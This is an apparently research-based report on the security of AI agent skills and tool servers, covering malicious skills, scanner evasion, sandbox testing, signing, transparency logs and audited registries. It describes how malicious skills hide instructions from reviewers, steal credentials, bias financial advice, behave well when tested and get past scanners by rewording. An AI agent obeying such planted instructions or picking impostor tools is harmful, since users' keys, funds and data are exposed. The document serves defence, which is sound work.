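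VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills for its latest study, up from 3,016 in February (*How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, 2026). These figures count all the skills analysed, not just the malicious ones, so they can't be compared with the percentages above.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone else could exploit or that could cause harm by accident, while a malicious skill has an author who intends harm. For example, a weather skill might tell the agent to put the user's API key directly into a command. A scanner is right to flag this skill, because the key might end up in a log where a stranger can read it, even if the author meant no harm.

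The Snyk audit uses critical flags for signs of an attack, such as hidden instructions or downloads from unknown sites, and high and medium flags for exposure to risk. For example, 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched third-party content, which might contain a prompt injection, and 8.7% had direct access to money. Any skill that checks a bank balance would be flagged for access to money. The team reviewed such cases and concluded that the concerns were genuine. The flags were therefore correct, but reporting them as malware would be a mistake.

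A user should remove a malicious skill, but a vulnerable one may only need a repair or tighter limits on what it can access.

An honest skill can also contain something that looks like an attack. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* describes a helper script in Anthropic's official skills for Office documents. The script makes another program load extra code to get around a restriction in some sandboxes, which malware also does. One of the fixed patterns in Cisco's scanner rated this a medium risk. The scanner's reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated it a low risk because the skill gave a reason for it. That reason is true, but an attacker could write a false one that is just as plausible.

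Intent is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually infer it from a combination of signs. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports that skills that collected credentials were more likely than others to also send data to an outside server. Either action can be innocent, since many skills need a key and many report errors to their developers. A skill that collects keys and also sends data to a server its description never mentions is much harder to explain as innocent.

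Low false-alarm rates should be read as cautiously as high prevalence figures. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical detectors flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh and caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But the same detectors had originally flagged those malicious skills, so a high detection rate was almost guaranteed. Popular skills are also more likely than new ones to be well written. The researchers warn that the result holds only for their test set.

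### What public scanners have missed

In June 2026, the security company Trail of Bits tested the scanners on ClawHub, all three on skills.sh, and Cisco's. It wrote four malicious skills, and each scanner approved at least one. Three of the skills took less than an hour in total to devise and build, and hid the harmful part where the scanners didn't check or couldn't interpret it. The fourth took a few hours, mostly trial and error, and gave a plausible business reason for a harmful settings change. Cisco's scanner detected the change but rated it low risk and labelled the skill safe. Saha and colleagues similarly found that innocent-sounding wording got many malicious skills through a copy of ClawHub's check.

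The test shows that a competent attacker can get past these particular scanners in an afternoon. It doesn't measure how often they miss ordinary attacks, because its four skills were written to defeat them. Trail of Bits also helped Cisco add a stricter mode that rejects files the scanner can't read. It praised ClawHub for allowing only certain file types, which greatly limits attackers while hardly affecting honest authors. Neither measure helps against the skill with the plausible reason, because that skill consists of ordinary text.

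Unit 42 looked for real malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026, and found five. Two were the traders' skills that reused ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite, and ClawHub's audit had caught neither. A third delivered the Mac malware from the original campaign and evaded scanners by exploiting a limit on what they would process. The security company JFrog had publicly reported that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May with a clean verdict from VirusTotal, which reflects a failure to act on a known report as much as a failure of scanning.

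The last two skills contained no conventional malware. One was letssendit, the scheme to pool agents' cryptocurrency. The other, money-radar, claimed to give advice on banks, brokers and currency exchanges. Before answering a financial question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, each with a link that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. A user would get what looked like expert advice, with no reason to suspect that the publisher was choosing the products.

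OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five examples don't give a miss rate, but scanners missed a well-known template, which suggests that better patterns alone would have caught some of the skills.

### The case against relying on any scanner

Trail of Bits concludes that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. One reason is that scanners have no precise specification of what a skill is supposed to do. Whether a network connection is theft or normal operation depends on the skill's purpose, and the main description of that purpose comes from the author. A reviewing model that accepts the author's explanations will approve a well-written attack, but one that ignores them will reject legitimate skills with unusual needs, such as Anthropic's Office skills.

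Even a perfect record of the money-radar skill's actions wouldn't show whether it is fraud or ordinary affiliate marketing. The agent follows the skill's instructions exactly when it downloads a product list and recommends products from it. Whether this is fraud depends on what the publisher told users and how it chose the products. That is partly a question about advertising rules, so a registry needs a policy on commissions before a scanner can enforce one.

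The other reason is that an attacker can run a public scanner privately, change the skill until it passes, and submit only the final version to the registry. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of the variants an attacker might write. An attacker who tries 20 unrelated variants has an 88% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.9²⁰). The chance may be higher if the attacker uses each result to improve the next variant.

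Ji and colleagues tested eight scanners on 1,613 malicious skills after automatically changing the skills' appearance but not their behaviour. With the more thorough of two methods, more than 90% of the skills that each scanner had originally flagged got past it. The starting point favoured the scanners, because all 1,613 skills were on published lists of known threats. The altered skills also had to remain useful, or nobody would install them, and in a separate test with two production agents the same alterations caused no measurable drop in performance.

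A registry can make its scanner harder for attackers to design around by keeping some checks private, giving publishers only a verdict instead of a list of findings, and limiting how often a new account can submit. These measures also make things harder for honest authors, who need to know why a scanner rejected their work. People who want to scan a skill themselves can't use the private checks.

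The argument that a clean scan doesn't prove safety is persuasive, but scanning is still useful. A basic check for known malware servers would have caught many of the ClawHavoc skills. Attackers who have to test and rewrite every skill to get past a scanner can publish fewer, and some will give up. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping pattern scanners as a quick first filter but not using them to decide what to trust.

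### What a sandbox adds

Changing how a harmful skill looks doesn't remove its effects. If it steals a password, something must still read the password and send it somewhere. Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate to detect malicious skills by such effects. A test works like this:

1. SkillDetonate starts an agent in a sandbox and has it use the skill.
2. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as a file of login keys, the sandbox supplies a unique marker in place of the contents, so no real secret is at risk.
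3. SkillDetonate follows the marker through the model's context and through every program and file that handles it. Because it records which program read and wrote which file, it can follow the data even if a script compresses or encrypts it.
4. If the skill creates new instructions during the run, the agent receives those too.
5. SkillDetonate reports a violation if marked data goes to an unapproved address, if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

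These general rules partly answer the objection about specifications, because SkillDetonate doesn't need a full account of a skill's purpose to flag it for sending someone's login keys to an unknown server. But someone still has to list the approved addresses and folders, and a legitimate backup skill could break the rules in normal use. The rules also wouldn't catch money-radar's biased recommendations.

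The SkillDetonate sandbox caught 96.7% of the synthetic attacks in SkillJect, averaged across the original skills and two altered forms. It caught 89.3% of attacks disguised by a method that other researchers had developed. On 622 real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench*, it caught 87.3% on average. Cisco's pattern scanner caught 98.6% of the real skills in their original form, compared with 87.6% for SkillDetonate. After the researchers altered the skills' appearance, Cisco's scanner caught only 10.1%, while SkillDetonate still caught 83.8%.

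Tracking data mostly helped SkillDetonate avoid false alarms. When the researchers turned tracking off and judged each suspicious action alone, SkillDetonate caught about as many attacks, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%. Many harmless skills read a private file or use the network, so the useful evidence is whether a skill sent the private data over the network.

Both headline rates are more uncertain than they look. The 622 real skills are those, out of 703, whose harmful behaviour the researchers could reproduce on a single Linux machine. If the other 81 counted as misses, the detection rate would be about 77%. Leaving out skills that a sandbox can't run is more likely to inflate the result, although Ji and colleagues argue that it makes the result conservative. The real skills also come from a few large campaigns, so the result might be very different for a new type of attack.

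The 2% false-alarm rate represents three false alarms in 150 tests, which covered only 50 benign skills in three forms each. Even if all 150 tests were independent, the true rate could be from about 0.4% to almost 6%. The benign skills came from the synthetic benchmark, and real skills may behave in more unusual ways.

Most misses among the real skills happened because the test agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it, so the sandbox had nothing to record. A skill may therefore pass because a cautious test agent refused an instruction that a user's less cautious agent would obey. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill, which would be safe only inside a sandbox.

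Other skills did nothing because they needed an account, a key or a server that was no longer running. An attacker can also write a skill that behaves well when it appears to be under test, as some conventional malware does. Repeated runs in more realistic environments would catch some of these skills, but Ji and colleagues accept that no test is guaranteed to reveal everything a skill can do. A sandbox test also can't detect later changes, like those in AIR's experiment.

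Each test takes about 153 seconds, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* considers this reasonable for a check that runs once, at installation. One machine could test about 560 skills a day, slightly more than people were submitting to ClawHub daily in early February. Testing every new version of every skill would take more machines, but a large registry could afford them.

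### A worked example with 100,000 skills

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, 1% of which are malicious (a figure assumed to keep the arithmetic simple). It uses a test that catches 87% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,850 | 97,150 | 100,000 |

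About 69% of the flagged skills are benign, even though the test correctly clears 98% of benign skills. Benign skills outnumber malicious ones 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more flags than catching most of the malicious ones. A registry that automatically blocked every flagged skill would remove more than two benign skills for each malicious one.

In this example, a pass is more informative than a flag. A pass lowers the chance that a randomly chosen skill is malicious from 1% to 0.13%, but someone who installs 30 skills that have passed still has about a 4% chance of getting at least one malicious skill.

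SkillDetonate detected 87% of the real malicious skills it was tested on, and it wrongly flagged 2% of the benign skills in a synthetic benchmark. Nobody has measured both rates on one representative sample from a registry, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict results on ClawHub. If the actual false-alarm rate were 0.4%, there would be 396 false alarms and most flags would be correct. At 6%, there would be 5,940, and only about one flag in eight would be correct.

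The share of malicious skills matters just as much. If it were 0.16%, as in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, the same test would catch 139 malicious skills, miss 21 and raise 1,997 false alarms, so more than 93% of its flags would be wrong. The same scanner can therefore look worse as a registry gets cleaner.

If 1% of the skills were malicious, human reviewers would have 2,850 flagged skills to examine. At 15 minutes each, this would take one person about 18 working weeks, which is manageable for a company running a large registry. Reading all 100,000 skills would take more than 600 weeks. Reviewers could clear most of the flagged benign skills and remove the malicious ones, but they would never see the 130 malicious skills that passed.

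The example also assumes that attackers publish their skills without testing them first. An attacker with access to the registry's test can keep rewriting a skill until it passes, so if the registry never changes the test, more of the new malicious skills will pass.

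## Signing schemes and verified publishers

A scan result applies only to the files scanned, and a user may download the skill weeks later from another catalogue. If the publisher or a reviewer signs the scanned files, users can check that they received the same ones. The cryptography is decades old and rarely the weak point. The harder problems are deciding whose signatures to trust and getting agents to check them.

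### Signing a skill step by step

Signing builds on the folder hash used for approvals and adds two operations:

- s = Sign(private key, h)
- Verify(public key, h, s) = true or false

Here h is the folder's hash and s is the signature. With ed25519, a widely used signing method, a signature takes up 64 bytes however large the skill is. The whole procedure works like this:

1. The publisher's software computes h from the ordered list of files and their hashes, as for an approval.
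2. It computes s from h and the private key.
3. The publisher releases s together with the skill.
4. The user's software computes the hash again from the files it downloaded.
5. It runs Verify with that hash, the signature and the publisher's public key. The agent loads the skill only if the result is true.

In the earlier travel-claims example, the folder's hash began with 7c1e, and changing one sentence of SKILL.md produced a hash beginning with b2d0. If the publisher had signed the original, Verify would return false for the changed folder and the software would refuse the skill. An attacker can compute the new hash, because hashing needs no secret, but can't sign it as the publisher without the private key. If the publisher had only put a hash on its download page, an attacker who controlled the page could have replaced both the skill and the hash.

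A signature protects only the files it covers. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes one signature for a skill's whole folder, stored in a separate file called skill.oms.sig. The signature uses OpenSSF Model Signing, a format developed for AI models. Under strict verification, the check fails if anyone changes a signed file or adds a new one. But the sample command in NVIDIA's announcement ignores added files, so an agent exploring the folder might read or run an unsigned file. NVIDIA's documentation recommends strict verification for production use.

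OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, is less consistent. The sample program in its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) verifies the text of a single file, so it would miss a changed script. *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise* asks for a signature over SKILL.md and every declared resource file, which still leaves out undeclared files. It also suggests putting the signing information in SKILL.md's metadata until the format has a proper field. Adding the signature to SKILL.md would change the file's hash, so the software would have to leave the signature out when computing the hash. Storing the signature in a separate file avoids this.

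Old signatures also remain valid. An attacker who controls a download site could offer last year's version of a skill, with a known security hole, and Verify would return true. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that each signed skill include a version number that can only rise. The agent's software then rejects any version older than one it has already seen. This doesn't protect a new user, whose software hasn't seen any version yet.

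### Whose key should count

A signature check passes for any matching pair of keys, including a pair that an attacker has just made. The public key therefore has to reach the user by a route the attacker doesn't control. NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds its skills. Someone who took over that repository could replace both the skills and the certificate, and a new user's check would still pass. Users who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

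With a long-lived publisher key, the publisher makes one key pair and signs with it for years. ClawHub's *Skillsign*, a community tool, signs skill folders this way and lets users keep a list of authors they trust. Users have to get each author's key themselves, unless the agent's developer includes it with the software or a shared directory supplies it.

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, lets publishers sign with an account they already have, such as an email or GitHub account. When the publisher logs in, Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a newly made key. The certificate expires after about ten minutes. The publisher's software signs the skill, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key. The log shows that the signature dates from those ten minutes, so users can still verify it years later. haiku.skills' *Signing and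 verification* describes this method for a Python skills package, where users choose which email addresses and automated GitHub workflows to trust.

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry, still in preview, checks that publishers control the names they use. Under its rules, only someone logged in to GitHub as alice can publish a server called io.github.alice/weather-server. To use a name beginning with com.example, a publisher must control example.com. The domain's owner proves this by publishing a public key in its DNS records or on its website, then signing a timestamp with the private key when logging in. The key signs only the timestamp, not the server's code, so users have to trust the registry about who published an entry. For one package format, an entry must include the package's SHA-256 hash. The registry doesn't validate this hash, according to its documentation, and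 leaves the check to the software that installs the package.

A curator can also sign skills by other authors after reviewing them, and users then need only the curator's key. NVIDIA's catalogue works partly like this. The company's product teams write the skills, and a central process scans and signs them, so one signature identifies both the publisher and the reviewer.

### Imitation, stolen accounts and malicious publishers

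The table shows how each arrangement copes with three attacks, assuming that the user's software does check.

| Basis of trust | An imitator publishes a lookalike | An attacker takes over the publisher's account | The genuine publisher is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived publisher key | Rejected if the user has the right key | Rejected unless the attacker also has the key | Accepted |
| Sigstore certificate | Rejected if the user names the expected account | Accepted, with a public record | Accepted, with a public record |
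| Registry name | Accepted under a different name | Accepted | Accepted |
| Curator's signature | Rejected if the curator notices | New versions need another review | Rejected only if the review finds the harm |

These checks expose an imitator only if someone has specified the genuine publisher, because an imitator who owns a lookalike name can prove that they own it.

*When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) tested whether models notice when an attacker's server imitates a genuine one. MCP requires tool names to be unique only within one server, so two servers connected to the same agent can offer tools with the same name. The researchers connected a genuine server and an attacker's server to clients running five models. When the two tools closely resembled each other, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often chose the attacker's. Claude Sonnet 5 more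 often asked the user for clarification, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes chose the attacker's tool and sometimes asked. Asking is better than silently choosing the wrong tool, but it means the model couldn't identify the provider by itself.

Anbiaee and colleagues conclude that clients should tie each tool to a verified provider. Ordinary software could do this before the model sees the tool, by comparing the server's verified name with the one the user chose. The names in the MCP registry would work for this if clients used them.

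A long-lived key on a separate device gives the best protection if an attacker steals a publisher's GitHub password, because the attacker can upload a false update but can't sign it. Sigstore identifies publishers by their accounts, so the same attacker could sign the update as the publisher. But many small authors would probably keep a long-lived key in a file on their computer, where malware could copy it. Sigstore is probably safer for them because there is no permanent key to steal.

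Long-lived keys are also hard to replace. A publisher who loses one has to ask users to accept a new key, and an attacker could send the same request. If the key is tied to a domain name, the owner can delete a stolen key from the DNS records. But the MCP registry accepts any key still listed there, so an old key that the owner forgot to remove keeps working. Any member of a GitHub organisation could once publish to the registry under its name. Now only the organisation's owners can, so fewer accounts would let an attacker hijack the name.

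A signature shows who released a tool, not whether the tool is safe, so a malicious publisher can pass every identity check. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested a validly signed tool that did its advertised job but leaked private data through a service it was allowed to contact. The tool passed the signature check and the check that the publisher's key hadn't changed, and it leaked data in all three trials. A defence from Meta that restricts which addresses a tool can contact also failed to stop the leak, because the service's address was on the approved list.

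Aun and colleagues propose running each call in a temporary copy of the tool that receives only the data the call's destination is allowed to receive. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, whereas the defences they compared it with had leaks in 5.9–74.5% of runs. The operator has to label the data and decide who may receive it. The method wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp from adding a hidden recipient, because the email service was allowed to receive the emails.

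### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log is a public record that people can add to but can't alter without others being able to notice. Suppose a log contains four skill releases with hashes a, b, c and d. The log's software hashes them in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

H is the hash function, and this structure is called a Merkle tree. The log's operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that the log contains c, the operator supplies d and H(a, b), and the user's software recomputes the root. A changed entry would give a different root. The number of hashes in a proof grows slowly with the size of the log, so a proof for a log of a million releases needs only about 20.

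Suppose an attacker uses a stolen account to sign a false update. If agents accept only signatures recorded in a public log, the attacker has to log the update, and the publisher can then spot a release they didn't make. Without a log, the attacker could send the update to one victim, and the publisher might never find out.

The log doesn't protect the people who install the update before anyone notices, and it helps only if somebody is watching. Small authors are unlikely to read a log every day, but a registry could email them whenever a new entry appears in their name. Independent observers also need to compare the signed roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

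OWASP wants registries to log every publication, update and deletion. Such a log would not have stopped the 386 malicious skills of 31 January, but it would have helped investigators by recording them. Investigators' totals for ClawHavoc differed partly because ClawHub had already removed many packages.

OWASP also calls for registries to sign a Merkle root for their whole catalogue, so that users could detect a file swapped in the registry's storage or on a mirror. The root covers malicious listings as well as legitimate ones, much as npm signs every package it accepts.

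### Build records for a text file

With compiled software, people can read the source code, but they run a separate file made from it. in-toto, an open framework, helps users check how that file was made from the source. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the required steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the hashes of its input and output files. A verifier checks that the records follow the plan and that the hashes match from one step to the next. SLSA, a related standard, sets requirements for records of which service built a file and from which source.

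A simple skill has no build step, because the SKILL.md in the repository is the file the agent reads, so a build record would add little information beyond the revision's hash. But in-toto can still be useful because its plan can include other steps, such as review and scanning. If the reviewer's record has the hash 7c1e but the release step starts from a file with the hash b2d0, somebody changed the skill after the review. The plan can also require different people to write and review the skill. An attacker with only the author's account then couldn't complete a release, which is a larger benefit than proving where a text file came from.

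Build records are more useful for skills that include compiled programs or pass through several repositories. NVIDIA copies skills from its product teams' repositories into its catalogue every day. A signed record could show which repository and revision each copy came from.

SkillLedger, an open-source project, already combines Sigstore, SLSA records, a transparency log and repeatable builds, and by default refuses a skill if verification fails. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (March 2026) still listed a similar combination as future work. The components were well established for other software by then, so the delay was mostly in applying them to skills.

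### Proposals for tool servers

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes the main signing proposal for tool servers, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, parameters, version and required permissions. The client verifies the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model. It also stores a hash of the approved definition and asks the user for approval again if the definition or its version changes. In another form of the scheme, a login service certifies the tool with a token tied to one version.

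This would stop a server from quietly rewriting a tool description after approval. Like other hashes of tool definitions, though, it can miss changes in the server's code. Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by letting a definition include a hash of the tool's programming interface, so a changed interface would require new approval. A tool that started copying documents without changing its interface would still pass the check.

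*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes certificates that withdraw an agent's access if the hash of any of its tools changes. It has the same limitation, because the hash for a closed-source tool covers only the public description.

ETDI is a prototype with no published performance measurements. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that providers would have to manage keys and users would face more approval requests. The scheme also needs both tool providers and client developers to adopt it, and neither gains much until the other adopts it too. A later proposal, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), comes with a request to extend MCP itself, which could avoid this adoption problem if the protocol's maintainers accepted it.

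*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi et al., 2026) describes a way to sign individual tool requests rather than the tools themselves. The operator's system turns each request into a short document, called a manifest, that contains what the user asked for, the chosen tool, the permitted actions and the time. The system signs the manifest only if it meets the operator's rules. It then verifies the signature before running the tool, and records the request in a Merkle log.

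In tests with up to 50,000 manifests, verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds, and the system rejected more than 98.7% of manifests that were expired, malformed, replayed or against the rules. Up to about 1.3% could still get through, which is a lot if attackers can keep trying. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that nobody steals the signing key, and they exclude attacks by insiders and attacks on the system that runs the model.

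The scheme protects requests from tampering and gives auditors a reliable record. It does not check the tool that receives the request, so it wouldn't have caught postmark-mcp.

### Do agents verify signatures by default?

The Agent Skills format still has no signature field, so agents have no standard place to look for a signature. MCP doesn't require servers to sign tool definitions. Unsigned skills and tools therefore load normally unless a company or a cautious user adds a check. Signing is "entirely optional" even in haiku.skills, which supports it.

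OWASP proposes the opposite default, that agents reject any unsigned skill. If developers adopted this now, most existing skills would stop working, and many users would turn the check off. A gradual change seems more realistic. Agents could first verify any signatures they find and reject unsigned updates to signed skills, then warn about all unsigned skills, and require signatures only once most authors provide them.

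A common signing standard would help. According to Li and colleagues, the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now governs both Agent Skills and MCP. It is therefore well placed to set the same signing rules for skills and tool servers, though it would still have to persuade the developers of competing agents to enforce them.

### Curated catalogues

NVIDIA runs the most developed signed catalogue among these examples. It calls a skill verified after cataloguing, scanning, evaluating, signing and documenting it. The scan looks for ordinary software risks and hidden instructions. According to NVIDIA, the evaluation measures whether the skill improves an agent's work, so it is mainly a test of quality. The documentation is a "skill card" that lists the skill's owner, licence, dependencies and known risks. Users can install the skills with the ordinary command-line installer,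 but checking a signature is a separate procedure. NVIDIA described the signing as an experiment when it announced the catalogue.

The strongest argument for a curated catalogue is that it offers everyone the shared review a company can give its employees. A curator can check whether a publisher is who it claims to be, whether a skill needs an outside web page, and whether an odd request fits the skill's purpose. Most users have neither the time nor the knowledge to do this. According to OWASP, Trail of Bits also wants companies to control who can publish and update skills in their internal catalogues.

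Reviewing every skill is manageable if the catalogue is small. If a curator accepts 500 skills and spends an hour on each, the initial review takes about 12 working weeks. If each skill then changes twice a month and each update takes 15 minutes to review, the updates take 250 hours a month, which is enough work for roughly one and a half full-time reviewers. Updates therefore take up most of the time, and a curator who reviews each skill only once will miss later changes like those in AIR's experiment.

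ChatGPT's plugin store shows that compulsory review is possible. Li and colleagues say the store combined automated and human checks. They attribute the low use of plugins to the programming required and the limited tasks plugins could do, so the store's closure is weak evidence that review drives developers away.

One objection is that a curator becomes very powerful. If a popular agent accepts skills from only one catalogue, the company that runs it can exclude competitors or charge authors for access. An attacker who steals the company's signing key can also reach every user at once. Phone app stores have raised similar concerns about competition, and the European Union now requires Apple to allow rival stores on iPhones.

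Having one organisation verify names and others review servers reduces this power. The official MCP Registry verifies who owns a server's name, but agent applications are meant to use other catalogues built on it. Several curators can then judge the same server differently, and users can choose whom to trust. But each organisation may assume another has done the checking. Under the MCP Registry's moderation policy, users should expect little or no moderation from the registry, which relies largely on npm, PyPI and other catalogues to do it. Yet postmark-mcp's publisher released the malicious version on npm.

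Curation can also exclude small authors, because a curator will naturally spend reviewers' limited time on well-known companies and popular skills. A student with a useful skill for a rare file format might wait months for a review, even though they could sign it for free through Sigstore with an ordinary email account. An agent could still run unreviewed skills in a sandbox, which would suit many skills with a narrow job.

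The most practical objection is that a badge may suggest more than the review established. NVIDIA's documentation says that signing "does not prove a skill is safe", and NVIDIA's release process lets staff accept a scanner's findings instead of fixing them. A verified skill can therefore have known risks, which should appear on its card. The documentation tells users to read the card and the scan report before enabling a skill, but NVIDIA's announcement says that no manual audit is needed for each installation because the agent loads the card alongside the skill. The agent can't confirm that the card is complete, however, and only the user knows which risks are acceptable.

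A badge would mislead users less if it named the reviewer, the exact version, the date and the checks performed. A label such as "NVIDIA scanned version 2.1 on 3 September and accepted one medium risk" is less reassuring than a green tick, but it gives users something to base a decision on. They could also tell when a newer version had not been reviewed.

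## Schemes that tie the reviewed text to the text the agent loads

A label that names the reviewed version protects a user only if software checks that the files the agent is about to load match that version. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examined eleven agent frameworks and found that they load SKILL.md without validating it or recording whose text it is. Where a framework did check a skill's origin, it used the result to grant access, not to refuse it.

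Some researchers want agents to load only the exact version of a skill that reviewers approved, and to give it only the permissions that the reviewers approved. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, a system that covers the whole path from a skill's submission to its loading.

### SIGIL from submission to loading

Suppose a publisher submits a skill for filling in travel claims.

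1. The publisher sends SIGIL the skill and a permission manifest, which lists the tools the skill uses, the data it may access and limits on its behaviour. SIGIL computes an identifier by hashing the content together with the publisher's identity, the previous version and the time.
2. At least five auditors claim the job, and each puts down a deposit, or stake. They may use any method, such as a scanner, a language model or a sandbox test. Each returns a signed vote of safe, unsafe or abstain, with a list of findings.
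3. A program counts the votes, weighted by each auditor's reputation, and approves the skill if the safe votes carry at least 60% of the weight.
4. SIGIL writes the skill, its manifest and the audit report to a registry whose entries nobody can alter unnoticed. If the publisher later changes the skill, the new version gets its own identifier and another audit.
5. When an agent requests the skill, a program called the Skill Verification Loader fetches the registry's record, checks the hash and compares the manifest with what the user permits. Only then does it put the skill into the model's context.

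Reputation runs from 0 to 1,000, and new auditors start at 100. If two auditors with 700 points each vote safe and three newcomers vote unsafe, the safe votes hold 1,400 of 1,700 points, or 82%, and SIGIL approves the skill. This makes it harder for an attacker to outvote established auditors with new accounts. The size of an auditor's deposit doesn't affect the vote, so an attacker can't gain influence just by depositing more.

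Auditors who vote with the majority earn a reward, while those who vote against it lose twice the base reward. If an approved skill later proves malicious, the auditors who approved it lose 30 reputation points and twice the base reward. They gain 15 points for approving a skill that causes no trouble.

The loader also limits what several skills can do together. If the travel skill declares file reading and network access, and another skill declares file reading and file writing, the agent may read files without asking but needs the user's permission to write files or use the network. This addresses the problem of one skill using another's permissions, but skills with different jobs have few permissions in common, so users who combine them could face many prompts.

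The loader puts these limits in the model's context, and the model can ignore them. Shen and colleagues present SIGIL as a complement to tools such as Progent, which check tool calls at run time. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* builds that check into the agent's software, which refuses any call that needs an undeclared capability and any irreversible call without a recorded decision.

### What the test figures measure

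The researchers collected 1,079 real skills and labelled 779 malicious and 300 benign. They used different parts of this collection for different tests.

| Result | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| 97.6% audit accuracy, with 1.5% of malicious skills missed | Six audit methods each had one equal vote on all 1,079 skills, and four safe votes approved a skill |
| 95.1% on changes after approval | They altered 50 clean skills in five ways each and submitted the 250 results for a new audit |
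| 100% on local tampering | They used the same 250 altered skills in place of approved local files, and the loader compared hashes |
| 90.2% on interference between skills | The loader's permission check faced 33 malicious skills |
| 51.7–157.6 ms to load a skill | They averaged 100 loads from each of four kinds of registry |

The 97.6% comes from six programs with fixed votes, not from auditors with reputations and money at stake. Shen and colleagues say it doesn't estimate how accurate a real committee would be. The combination missed 2.4% of malicious skills, compared with 5.7% for the best single method. But that method rejected no benign skills, while the combination rejected 4.5%. In a registry where 1% of skills are malicious, about 82% of the combination's rejections would be wrong. The researchers also used scanner findings to pick candidates for labelling, which may favour audit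 methods that rely on similar scanners.

The 95.1% is the share of harmful updates that the auditors rejected when the researchers submitted them openly. About 12 of the 250 would have passed, and the loader would then have accepted them as approved versions. The figure doesn't measure how often the hash check catches secret changes, which SIGIL's registry doesn't accept.

The perfect score on local tampering is expected of a working hash check and applies only when the agent uses the loader.

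The result for interference is less clear. The paper reports 90.2% and mentions one missed case, but one miss in 33 would give 97.0%, and 90.2% corresponds to about three misses. The test also covers only attacks that need extra permissions, but two skills could cause harm through their wording or outputs while staying within the permissions they share.

Few users would notice the loading time. Fetching the record takes up almost all of it, because the loader's own checks take less than half a millisecond. The slowest registry was on Solana, a public blockchain, and the fastest was an ordinary database designed to reveal tampering. Publishers would also have to wait for the audit, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that timely reviews depend on attracting enough auditors.

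### Honest and careful auditors

SIGIL assumes that honest auditors hold most of the reputation. In a simulation where 40% of the auditors were malicious, five-member committees approved a malicious skill only 0.84% of the time, largely because new accounts had little weight. Attackers who earned as much reputation as everyone else would succeed far more often. If eight of 20 equally weighted auditors were malicious and a program drew five at random, about 30% of draws would include the three or more malicious auditors needed to approve the skill.

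Even that calculation may be too favourable, because SIGIL's auditors volunteer for each job. A malicious publisher's allies could volunteer to audit its skills before anyone else does. Assigning auditors at random would remove this advantage.

The researchers also use game theory to argue that honest voting is the only stable strategy. Their analysis assumes that all other auditors vote honestly and that nobody offers a bribe larger than the penalty. The second assumption is hard to accept. The most expensive audit method they measured used about 2.8% of the monthly allowance on a $20 subscription, or 56 cents. If the base reward roughly covers that cost, the penalty for a wrong vote is a little over a dollar. A bribed auditor also loses reputation and some future rewards with it, but a thief who expects to empty cryptocurrency wallets could easily pay more than the penalty and the lost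 rewards combined.

Raising the penalty might also discourage honest auditors from reviewing difficult skills. When the penalty was four times the base reward, an auditor who was right 80% of the time lost money over 600 rounds.

If most of a committee takes bribes, the honest minority pays the penalties. These dissenters can recover some of the money if a later audit reverses the decision, because they share 40% of the penalties collected from the members who approved the skill. After a three-to-two vote, each of the two dissenters would get back 60% of what they had lost, plus a reputation bonus.

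Auditors must also be competent and willing to do the work. Suppose 1% of submissions are malicious, the other auditors always vote correctly, and one auditor votes "safe" every time without reading anything. In the simulation, an auditor at top reputation earns 0.56 credits for a correct vote and loses 1.12 for a wrong one. At that reputation, the lazy auditor would average about 0.543 credits per skill. A perfect auditor would earn only about 0.017 more per skill, and that difference would have to cover the cost of each audit. SIGIL could expose lazy auditors by planting known malicious skills in the queue.

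### A loader that the agent can't avoid

Shen and colleagues assume that the AI provider makes the loader the only way to load a skill and that an attacker can't replace the loader. That is a large change from current practice, in which agents commonly open SKILL.md with an ordinary shell command that can open any other text file. If a copied project contains an unapproved skill, the agent may read and follow it without using the loader.

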